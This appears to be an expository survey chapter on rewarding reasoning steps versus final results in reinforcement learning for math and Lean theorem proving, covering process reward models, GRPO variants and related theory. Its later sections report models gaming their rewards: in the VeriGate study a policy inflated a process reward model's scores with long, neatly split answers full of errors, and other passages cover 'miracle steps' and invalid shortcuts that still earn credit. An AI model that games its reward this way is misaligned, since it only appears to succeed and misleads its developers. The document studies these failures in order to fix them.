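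The comparison with E is harder to interpret. The learning prover's total includes every conjecture it proved at any time during the seven days, with no separate test set. It also had 1,000 processes for each group of problems, plus graphics processors for training. But E generated clauses 25.6 times faster and had been developed for almost two decades. The learning prover found a shorter proof for 98% of the conjectures that both proved, but it kept looking for new proofs after its first success, which shortened its proofs by 13% on average.

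### Training a prover and a source of conjectures

A system can also use relabelled goals to learn which statements are worth trying to prove. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, which starts with only the axioms of an area of mathematics and a randomly initialized language model. The model proposes conjectures, constrained to be well formed, and then guides the search for their proofs.

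At first, most of Minimo's conjectures are false or too hard to prove. In arithmetic, it might propose 2 + 1 = 0. The search for a proof fails but derives 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo traces this fact back through the search, removes any steps that didn't contribute, and stores the rest as a proof. The prover learns from the steps, and the conjecture generator learns from the statement as an example of a true one. To avoid filling the training data with trivial facts such as 0 = 0, which constantly come up in searches, Minimo adds only goals that are new to it. A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements.

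Minimo also trains the generator on the difficulty of each statement, measured by how probable its proof was under the current policy. It labels the statements with the least probable 10% of proofs as hard, then prompts the generator for more hard statements. Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each in logic, arithmetic and group theory. The prover solved only 10–20% of the early conjectures. Without relabelling, the conjectures it could prove became easy in all three fields and stayed that way. With relabelling, they remained much harder as the prover improved. The trained system also proved more theorems from a logic textbook and a game that teaches formal proof, neither of which was in its training data.

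The harder conjectures were mostly just longer. In group theory, where $e$ is the element that leaves others unchanged, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$. Both sides of the conclusion equal $e$. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a growing library of lemmas, without which the system has to prove everything from the axioms. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) adds that progress was starting to level off within the five rounds.

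### Scoring each tactic in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs written by people or language models. A proof is a sequence of *tactics*, commands that each replace the current goal with simpler ones, until no goals are left. According to *ProofBridge* (2025), Lean responds to a tactic by either updating the remaining goals or returning an error that identifies the faulty tactic. A failed proof therefore comes with information about where it went wrong.

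*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses this information to train language models that write a whole proof at once. If the proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, while the faulty tactic and every tactic after it score −0.1. The later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them as a continuation of an invalid proof.

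They then subtract the average success rate of the group of proofs for the same theorem, and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of each tactic. That token usually determines which tactic the model is using, such as `intro` or `apply`, and so has a large effect on the rest of the step. If one of four proofs succeeds, the first tokens of tactics get these advantages:

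| Tactic | GRPO | Tactic score minus average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| At the first error or later | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

A correct step in a failed proof therefore gets nearly the same penalty as the error. The tactic scores matter more when all four proofs fail. GRPO then gives every token an advantage of 0, but the tactics still get −0.05 or −0.1, so the model can learn from theorems it never proves.

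Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, a set of undergraduate ones. The table gives the percentage of theorems that each model proved in 32 or 64 attempts, with standard deviations:

| Model and attempts | MiniF2F, outcome only | MiniF2F, with tactic scores | ProofNet, outcome only | ProofNet, with tactic scores |
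|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 32 | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, 64 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, 32 | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, 64 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |

The tactic scores helped in seven of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the other, but the gains were small. For DeepSeek-Prover on MiniF2F, the gain was 1.0 point with 32 attempts, which is two or three of the 244 test problems. With 64 attempts it was 0.4 points, no larger than the standard deviation of either result. The scores add almost no computation, since outcome-only training also has to run Lean on every proof.

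It isn't clear that the gains come from locating the error. In another experiment with STP-Lean, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same score of −0.1, which removes the information about where the proof failed. The model still proved 57.7% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64, about the same as with separate scores for each tactic, though it did about a point worse on ProofNet. Much of the improvement on MiniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic, or from the penalties when every proof fails.

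### Valid, used and helpful

A step can have three properties that are easy to confuse. It is *valid* if it obeys the rules of the logic, *used* if the finished proof depends on it, and *helpful* if it makes the search more likely to succeed or quicker to finish. Selecting the alarm clause in the earlier refutation was valid but neither used nor helpful. Selecting R at step 8 would have been helpful, but the proof didn't use it because the prover took another route. A step can also be used without being helpful, if it belongs to an unnecessary detour.

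Lean's errors show which steps were invalid, while labels from finished proofs show which steps were used. Kim and Yun give every tactic in a successful proof a score of 1, even one that proves a fact the rest of the proof never needs, so their scores don't show which steps were used.

They give an example of valid steps that lead nowhere, from a problem in the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for all functions $f$ on the integers that satisfy

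$$f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$$

for every $a$ and $b$. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, such as $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and simplified the results. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which failed because the goal was about an unknown function. All nine substitutions were valid, but facts about a few particular values can't settle what $f$ does at every integer. They scored −0.05 each, the same as the opening `intro`, which is a sensible way to start the proof.

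Kim and Yun acknowledge this limitation. They justify their scores with a simplified model in which the chance of completing the proof rises after every valid tactic and drops to 0 at the first error. In practice, valid tactics raise this chance only on average. Suppose the model's next tactic has a 50% chance of being an error, a 25% chance of being a valid step into a dead end, and a 25% chance of being a valid step to a state with an 80% chance of success. Before the tactic, the chance of success is 20%. The first kind of valid step lowers it to 0, even though Lean reports no error, and the second raises it to 80%.

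*MathAdv* (2026), a study of language models that write Lean proofs, found the same problem more widely, reporting failed proofs in which the model chose a valid tactic that couldn't establish the current claim. Measuring whether a tactic helps requires an estimate of how close the proof is to completion. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain after each candidate tactic. *IneqAgent* (2026) has a language model compare the proof before and after a step and score the progress from 0 to 1, using Lean's output to check whether the progress is real. Its instructions rule out credit for longer text, or for deleting the placeholder that marks a missing proof without supplying the proof. Both systems can distinguish a useful tactic from a merely valid one, but their scores are predictions and can be wrong in the same ways as a critic's.

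## Rewards for steps compared with rewards for results

Lean checks every tactic in a formal proof, but no such checker exists for ordinary mathematical prose or for an agent's work on a website. To reward single steps in these settings, developers need another source of scores, usually a trained model. Rewarding only the final result takes far fewer resources. Researchers have compared the two approaches since 2022.

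### Reward models and the feedback behind them

A *reward model* is a model trained to score another model's output. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores the result of a whole attempt, and a *process reward model* (PRM) scores its individual steps. Developers use both kinds to supply rewards during training and to pick the best of several finished answers, which is called reranking.

The terms *outcome reward model* and *process reward model* describe what a model scores, whatever feedback it was trained on. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) distinguish the models from the feedback, which they call *outcome supervision* when it covers a whole attempt and *process supervision* when it covers each step. They note that a developer can train either kind of model without collecting the matching kind of feedback.

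*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an outcome reward model (ORM) that learned only from final answers but makes a prediction after every step. Suppose a solution has five steps, the third is wrong, and so is the final answer. The ORM's training label is "incorrect" at all five steps, because it is trained to predict whether the final answer will be correct. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to predict whether the steps so far are correct, so its labels are "correct" for the first two steps and "incorrect" from the third onwards. The ORM is much like a critic in that it scores each step without having been trained on step feedback.

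### Three sources of step scores

The most direct source of step rewards is human labels. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had annotators mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were misleading or unpromising but technically valid. The published dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

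Math-Shepherd (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the annotators with rollouts. It samples several continuations from the end of each step, as VinePPO does to estimate values, and labels the step with the share that succeed. In a simpler version, the label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. A PRM then learns to predict these labels, so it can score new solutions without further rollouts.

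PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues published in 2025, needs neither annotators nor rollouts from intermediate steps. It trains a language model $\pi_\phi$ on whole solutions $y$, labelled only by whether the final answer is right. The solution's score is the logarithm of its probability under this model divided by its probability under a fixed reference model:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

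Training makes this score high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. As in the derivation of REINFORCE, the logarithm splits into one term per token, which serves as that token's reward. With $\beta = 1$, a token whose probability is 0.4 under the trained model and 0.2 under the reference gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The labels constrain only the sum of the terms, so the tokens that mattered don't necessarily get the largest rewards.

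### A chance of success is not a verdict on the step

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One solution pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, but claims that there are 49 such pairs when there are 50. Seven of eight continuations from this wrong step still reach the correct answer, 5,050, perhaps because the model notices the error or remembers the answer. Another solution begins 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10. Each sum is right, but 96 additions remain, and only two of eight continuations complete them without an error.

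The wrong step gets a score of 0.875 and the correct ones get 0.25. If the label records only whether any continuation succeeded, both solutions get a 1. The scores also depend on which model writes the continuations, since one that does addition reliably would bring the second solution's scores close to 1 with no change to its text. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to labels of this kind in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. The scores are sound estimates of value, but they don't measure whether the reasoning is correct.

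Even a perfectly measured chance of success can mislead an agent that collects it as a reward at every step. Jia and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two rooms and earns nothing for that choice. It can then earn 1 or 0 in the left room, or 2/3 or 1/2 in the right room. The choice of room is scored by what the agent would earn if a given policy took over afterward. That policy goes left and takes the worse option in either room, so going left scores 0 and going right scores 1/2. Adding the reward for the second choice gives a best total of 1 on the left and 7/6 on the right, so the agent learns to go right even though the best result is on the left.

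| Path | Sum of continuation values | Sum of advantages | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, better option | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Right room, better option | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of continuation values goes right and earns 2/3 instead of 1, because the sum counts the prospects of the right room twice. Advantages avoid this double counting because they add up to the return minus the starting value, even along a path that the policy wouldn't take, as the key-and-door example showed. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best.

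### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution has at least one wrong step. They estimated reasoning error from human ratings of 200 correctly answered problems per model.

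Some of their models learned by imitating human-written solutions, which counts as process supervision. Others started from five worked examples in the prompt and learned from their own samples. In each round, these models generated 96 solutions per problem and trained on those with the right answer, or on the one the ORM scored highest. The table gives errors in percent. The lower end of each range counts only mistakes that both raters found, and the upper end counts mistakes that either found.

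| Training | Choice among 96 answers | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Own samples with right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Own samples with high ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then high ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
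| Human solutions, then high PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Training only on whether the final answer was right led to nearly the same final-answer error as imitating human solutions, but it produced considerably more faulty reasoning. Adding an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) removed most of that difference. The ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. On school arithmetic, checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues caution that this effect may be specific to the dataset.

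In the last two rows, the differences between the ORM and the PRM are far smaller than the disagreement between raters, so they don't distinguish the two models. Also, because only 1,560 labelled solutions were available, the PRM's training started from the ORM's parameters, so the PRM didn't learn from step feedback alone.

### Competition problems in 2023

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and far more labels. They tested only how well each reward model could pick a correct solution from many, and didn't use either one to train the model that wrote the solutions. With up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose correctly on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics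 exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human annotators and trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions. One learned from the large PRM's step labels, another from its label for each whole solution, and the last from an automatic check of the final answer. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution of ten steps they added at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information to the whole-solution label.

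Step labels gave the best results at every training set size. But labelling solutions with the large PRM also worked noticeably better than checking their final answers. Final-answer checks produce false positives by labelling solutions correct when they reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Part of the gap between PRMs and ordinary ORMs therefore comes from wrong labels rather than the lack of feedback on steps. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's labels the fairer baseline but leave the choice to the reader. Their 78.2% result also includes false positives, because the test checks only final answers.

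### Step judges in 2026

These two studies are now dated, because models trained on outcome rewards alone, such as R1-Zero, have since learned to reason at length, and the models that judge steps have improved. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues compared many of these judges on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

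| Judge | Source of training feedback | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model trained with Math-Shepherd labels | Continuations | 28.9 |
| EurusPRM, first stage (from PRIME) | Final results | 34.5 |
| 7B model trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final results | 85.2 |
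| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

The table shows that a small reasoning model with no training as a judge can beat a PRM trained on human labels. It can't be used to rank the sources of feedback, because the judges differ in size, base model and data.

TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision) is Fan and colleagues' method. A model reads a problem and a candidate solution, thinks at length, and then writes a label for each step and a verdict on the result. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. GRPO then reinforces the whole response. Checking the steps tends to produce better verdicts, so training also strengthens the checking. TIPS deliberately uses this effect, which Uesato and colleagues had seen in their ORM.

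On a shared base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, TIPS raised the F1 score from 63.8 to 77.7 with 3,200 labelled solutions. ImplicitPRM, which uses the same log-probability ratios as PRIME, reached 41.5 with 197,000. A method that uses continuations to label steps reached 61.7. TIPS's gain depended on written reasoning, since training improved F1 by only 0.7 points when the model had to output its labels without thinking first.

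Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the thinking $Z$ must contain about the true step labels $Y$:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

Here $D$ is the true result, $R$ is what the model has encoded before it starts thinking, and $P_e$ is the error rate of its verdicts. Suppose that before the thinking, the result has two equally likely values (1 bit), the verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.1 bits of doubt about the result. Then the thinking must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. That isn't enough to locate an error in a long solution, so the bound explains why the method can work but not why it works so well.

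The bound also implies that the effect should weaken when a model finds a shortcut to the verdict or when the steps do not determine the result, as may happen in agent tasks. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, its verdicts kept improving while its F1 score peaked early and then fell. On AgentProcessBench, a similar test for agents that use tools, TIPS raised three base models' accuracy in finding the first error from 42.5% to 45.0%, from 43.7% to 49.1% and from 41.5% to 46.0%. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail without taking a clearly invalid step, because they leave something out, gather too little evidence or explore unproductively.

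Getting better at finding errors doesn't always make a judge better at choosing between answers. When the judges picked one of eight solutions, the prompted Qwen3-4B-Thinking was right 72.8% of the time, and TIPS raised this only to 73.3%. A majority vote was right 67.8% of the time.

### When totals are as informative as parts

Jia and colleagues asked whether outcome feedback is inherently less informative than step feedback. They consider an agent that learns from a fixed log of attempts, which records each attempt's total reward but not the step rewards that add up to it. They fit a model of the step rewards so that its sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. They then use the model to fill in the missing step rewards and run any standard algorithm on the completed log.

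Suppose a machine has 20 switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to a total, and a log records the totals from attempts with random settings. Switch 7 is on in half of the attempts, so comparing the average totals with it on and off gives its contribution. The same comparison works for every switch, although the best combination appears only about once in a million attempts.

*Coverage* expresses this difference. The coefficient $C$ compares how often the new policy takes each action in each state with how often the log contains it:

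$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{log}}(s,a)}$$

For a policy that turns on every switch, $C$ is 2. The same ratio for whole trajectories is 2²⁰, or about a million. It would be natural to expect outcome feedback to depend on the larger number, but Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller one is enough. With $n$ attempts of $H$ steps, the error in the estimated total reward of policy $\pi$ is, up to a constant, at most

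$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure.

The difficulty in the proof is that a fitted model can have the right totals but the wrong rewards for individual steps. Suppose roads A and B lead to a bridge, and roads C and D lead on from it. If the model's reward for A is 0.1 too high and its reward for C is 0.1 too low, its total for A then C is correct. But the log also contains B then C, and that total will be wrong unless the reward for B is also 0.1 too high. Similarly, the total for A then D will be wrong unless the reward for D is 0.1 too low. The only errors that can remain cancel on every route, so they don't change the total for any policy. This works because what follows the bridge doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. The log may not constrain the errors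 in this way at some states, but those states must be rare in the log, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often.

This finding doesn't settle the dispute over human step labels. It assumes that the step rewards add up to the final result, but labels for correct reasoning don't. It also ignores factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, and these factors can be large in practice. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so the last state contains the whole solution and $C$ becomes as large as the ratio for trajectories. The standard guarantees for step feedback use the same coefficient, so this weakens both guarantees and gives step feedback no advantage.

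### When only the parts are informative

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that gather their own experience. They found a similar equivalence when some dataset could cover all the relevant policies well. They also constructed tasks in which learning from results takes exponentially longer than learning from rewards for each step.

In these tasks, the agent picks one of many directions $a$ in a space with $d$ dimensions, which takes it to a state that records the pick. One direction, $v$, is the secret target. The product $a \cdot v$ is 1 for the target and smaller for every other pick. The two steps have these average rewards:

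$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 + a\cdot v + \max(0,\ a \cdot v - b)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - a \cdot v\big]$$

The second reward alone indicates how close the pick was, as in a game of "warmer" and "colder". An agent that sees it can combine picks in different directions to work out where the target lies, which takes on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. When the rewards are added, the informative terms cancel:

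$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\ a \cdot v - b)$$

The directions are far enough apart that $a \cdot v$ exceeds $b$ only when the agent picks the target. With $b = 2/3$, the target has an average total of 7/9 and every other direction has 2/3. An agent that sees only totals has to try the directions one by one, and in 100 dimensions there can be about 640 million of them.

This is compatible with the earlier theorem because the coverage condition fails. Each pick leads to its own state, so the attempts in any log must be split among 640 million possibilities, and $C$ is at least that large for some policy. Step rewards avoid this problem because the reward for one pick carries information about all the others, which is lost when the rewards are added together.

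Although the exact cancellation is artificial, poor coverage is a real problem. In the task with twenty necessary choices, an agent acting at random reaches the last choice with no mistakes about once in 500,000 episodes. If it were told after each choice whether that choice was right, it would need only a few episodes. The coverage condition therefore sets aside the exploration problem, where step feedback can help most.

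### Costs, boundaries and exploitable scores

Human labels are expensive and not always reliable. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of theirs because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each label 2.6 times as useful, but annotators still have to understand the task. Rollouts replace this labour with computation, but their labels measure how often a step leads to a correct final answer rather than whether the step itself is correct.

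It is also unclear what counts as a step. Both early studies used line breaks to separate steps, and Lightman and colleagues first trained their model to write one step per line. They scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct. If each step has a probability of 0.98, a solution of 10 steps scores 0.82 and one of 30 steps scores 0.55. Splitting the same argument into more lines can therefore lower its score.

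The most serious problem appears when a policy trains on the PRM's scores. A reranker chooses among answers that a model wrote without regard to the PRM, whereas training pushes a policy toward whatever the PRM scores highly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, replacing the verifier's reward with the product of a PRM's step scores. On hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The answers were long and neatly divided into steps but contained basic errors. A different PRM gave them an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the PRM used in training.

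### Letting a verifier gate the step scores

VeriGate uses step scores only when the verifier provides no signal. If a group of answers contains both successes and failures, it applies ordinary GRPO. If all the answers fail, it gives each step the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end of the solution, then normalizes these sums over the group to obtain advantages.

The table gives average accuracy in percent, calculated from the scores that Agrawal and colleagues list for six mathematical benchmarks.

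| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6 | not reported |
| Product of step scores, no verifier | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7 | not reported |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The gate accounts for most of the difference between the methods that use a PRM. Adding it to the product of step scores raised the smaller model from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's finer credit added about one more point. VeriGate beat GRPO by only 3.0 and 1.6 points; the reported gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative changes. The AMC benchmark alone accounts for about 70% of the smaller model's gain over GRPO, and Dr. GRPO comes within 1.2 points of VeriGate without a PRM.

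Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages don't change if a policy raises all the summed scores for a prompt by the same amount. But raising every step's score by the same amount doesn't meet this condition, because a sum over ten remaining steps rises ten times as much as a sum over one. If scores lie between 0 and 1, more steps also mean larger sums. A solution of four steps that each score 0.8 starts with a sum of 3.2, and the same text cut into eight such steps starts with 6.4. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that poor division into steps can weaken the method.

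The gate also doesn't protect training while the PRM is in use. Before training, all sampled answers failed on 45.6% of the MATH prompts for the smaller model and on 82.9% of a harder set. On those prompts, the PRM's scores alone determine which wrong answers are reinforced, and Agrawal and colleagues found that these scores were least reliable on the harder problems. Lean's tactic scores avoid this problem because they come from a proof checker, so a policy can't raise them by imitating the style of a good proof.

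## Right results reached by wrong steps

A verifier that checks only the final answer can judge every answer correctly and still give the full reward to a solution that got there through bad reasoning. (The next section covers verifiers that accept wrong results.)

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a model has to calculate 24 × 15 − 60. It writes 24 × 15 = 350, then 350 − 60 = 300. The first result should be 360, so it is 10 too low, and 350 − 60 is 290, so the second is 10 too high. The errors cancel, and the final answer of 300 is correct. The verifier gives a reward of 1, and the update makes both errors more likely.

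Over many attempts, training still discourages the wrong product. Suppose the model gets the product wrong in 20% of attempts. It reaches 300 in only 5% of those attempts and in 90% of the others, so it succeeds in 73% overall. With that average as the baseline, the wrong product gets +0.27 when a later error cancels the mistake and −0.73 otherwise. Its average credit is 0.05 × 0.27 − 0.95 × 0.73 = −0.68.

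Averaging over more episodes doesn't remove the credit for the wrong subtraction. Once the model has written 350, subtracting correctly gives 290 and no reward, while the wrong subtraction gives 300 and a reward of 1, so the error has a positive advantage in that state. Going back to fix the product would earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor that over the wrong subtraction. The damage is limited because the model writes 350 less often as training continues. The same slip after a correct product also leads to a wrong answer, and a network that shares weights between the two situations learns from those failures too.

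### When averaging favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a general version of this argument for GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in large groups the expected advantages are

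$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. That condition is less safe to assume than it seems, because $\beta$ is an average over every kind of bad reasoning, and some kinds succeed very often.

Suppose the training problems ask for the largest possible value of some expression, and in 95% of them the maximum occurs when all the variables are equal. A model that assumes this without proof gets 95% of the answers right. A model that works through the full derivation gets only 80% right, because it has more chances to make a mistake in the long algebra.

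| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Success rate | Success rate minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 50% | 80% | +0.285 |
| Assuming the variables are equal | 10% | 95% | +0.435 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 40% | 5% | −0.465 |

Here $\alpha$ is 80% and $\beta$ is 23%, so the condition holds and full derivations become more common. But the invalid shortcut has the largest advantage, and its share grows faster. Once training has removed all unsound reasoning except the shortcut, $\beta$ is 95% and the condition fails. From then on, training replaces derivations with the shortcut, and extra episodes make this more certain.

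Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training as the model loses its spurious habits. But they acknowledge that a bias from earlier training can lead to the right answer by coincidence, and that GRPO could then reinforce that bias.

### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models reach right answers through flawed solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for right answers only, then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four math benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the solutions and classified the flaws, discarding a few problems they couldn't judge.

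| Flaw | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Suddenly writing the correct x = 1003 after confused steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
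| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws aren't equally serious. One extra line would fix a solution that omits the check that x isn't 0, but cancelling the 6s isn't a valid method. The reported share of unsound solutions therefore depends on how strict the judge is.

Miracle steps suggest that the model had the answer before it had a derivation. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 64 different random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized many answers before this training,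 but they note that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, rewarding the final answer reinforces recall along with whatever text came before the answer.

To measure the problem on a larger scale, they used Gemini to judge whether each solution was sound. On the 2024 AIME, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and sound was 26.7%, 31.2 points lower than the chance that at least one had the right answer. The large number of attempts inflates this gap, since 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Gemini was also too strict. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound, but accepted only 9 of the 304 they considered unsound.

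### Rewards for the whole solution

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric reward. Gemini wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, with points for steps such as checking conditions and justifying each step from the ones before. A smaller model learned to mark solutions against these schemes, and its marks were used as the reward. After this training, the chance of at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The gap between this figure and the one based on final answers alone shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points.

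Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. However, these counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks, so they may overstate the improvement. People who checked solutions found a smaller change, judging 152 of 403 unsound (38%) after outcome training and 153 of 457 (33%) after rubric training. Rubric training therefore seems to have added many sound solutions without removing most of the unsound ones.

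Other methods also give the judge more than a final answer. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a complete reference solution, because even a perfect judge can't always tell whether reasoning is sound by comparing it with the final answer alone. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model argue separately that a claim is true, that it is false and that the premises don't settle it. Lean checks the proofs in the arguments for true and false, and each argument gets its own credit on top of the credit for the final answer. An invalid proof can therefore lose credit even when the answer is right. This method requires translating the problem into Lean, which is much easier for logic puzzles than for most other tasks.

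### Does training on results make reasoning sounder?

Uesato and colleagues found that right answers more often rested on faulty reasoning when models were trained on outcomes than when they were trained to imitate human solutions. This comparison doesn't settle whether outcome training improves or harms the reasoning a model starts with. More recent studies compare models before and after training, and their results conflict.

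Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and had another model check each solution several times. Among right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the start of training and kept rising, on both easy and hard questions. They also compared an existing DAPO model with its base model on the AIME. The base model caught up after enough attempts when only the answer counted, but it stayed behind at up to 1,024 attempts when the reasoning also had to be sound. Part of the base model's apparent ability over many attempts was therefore luck. After 180 training steps, the model they trained answered most easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flaws.

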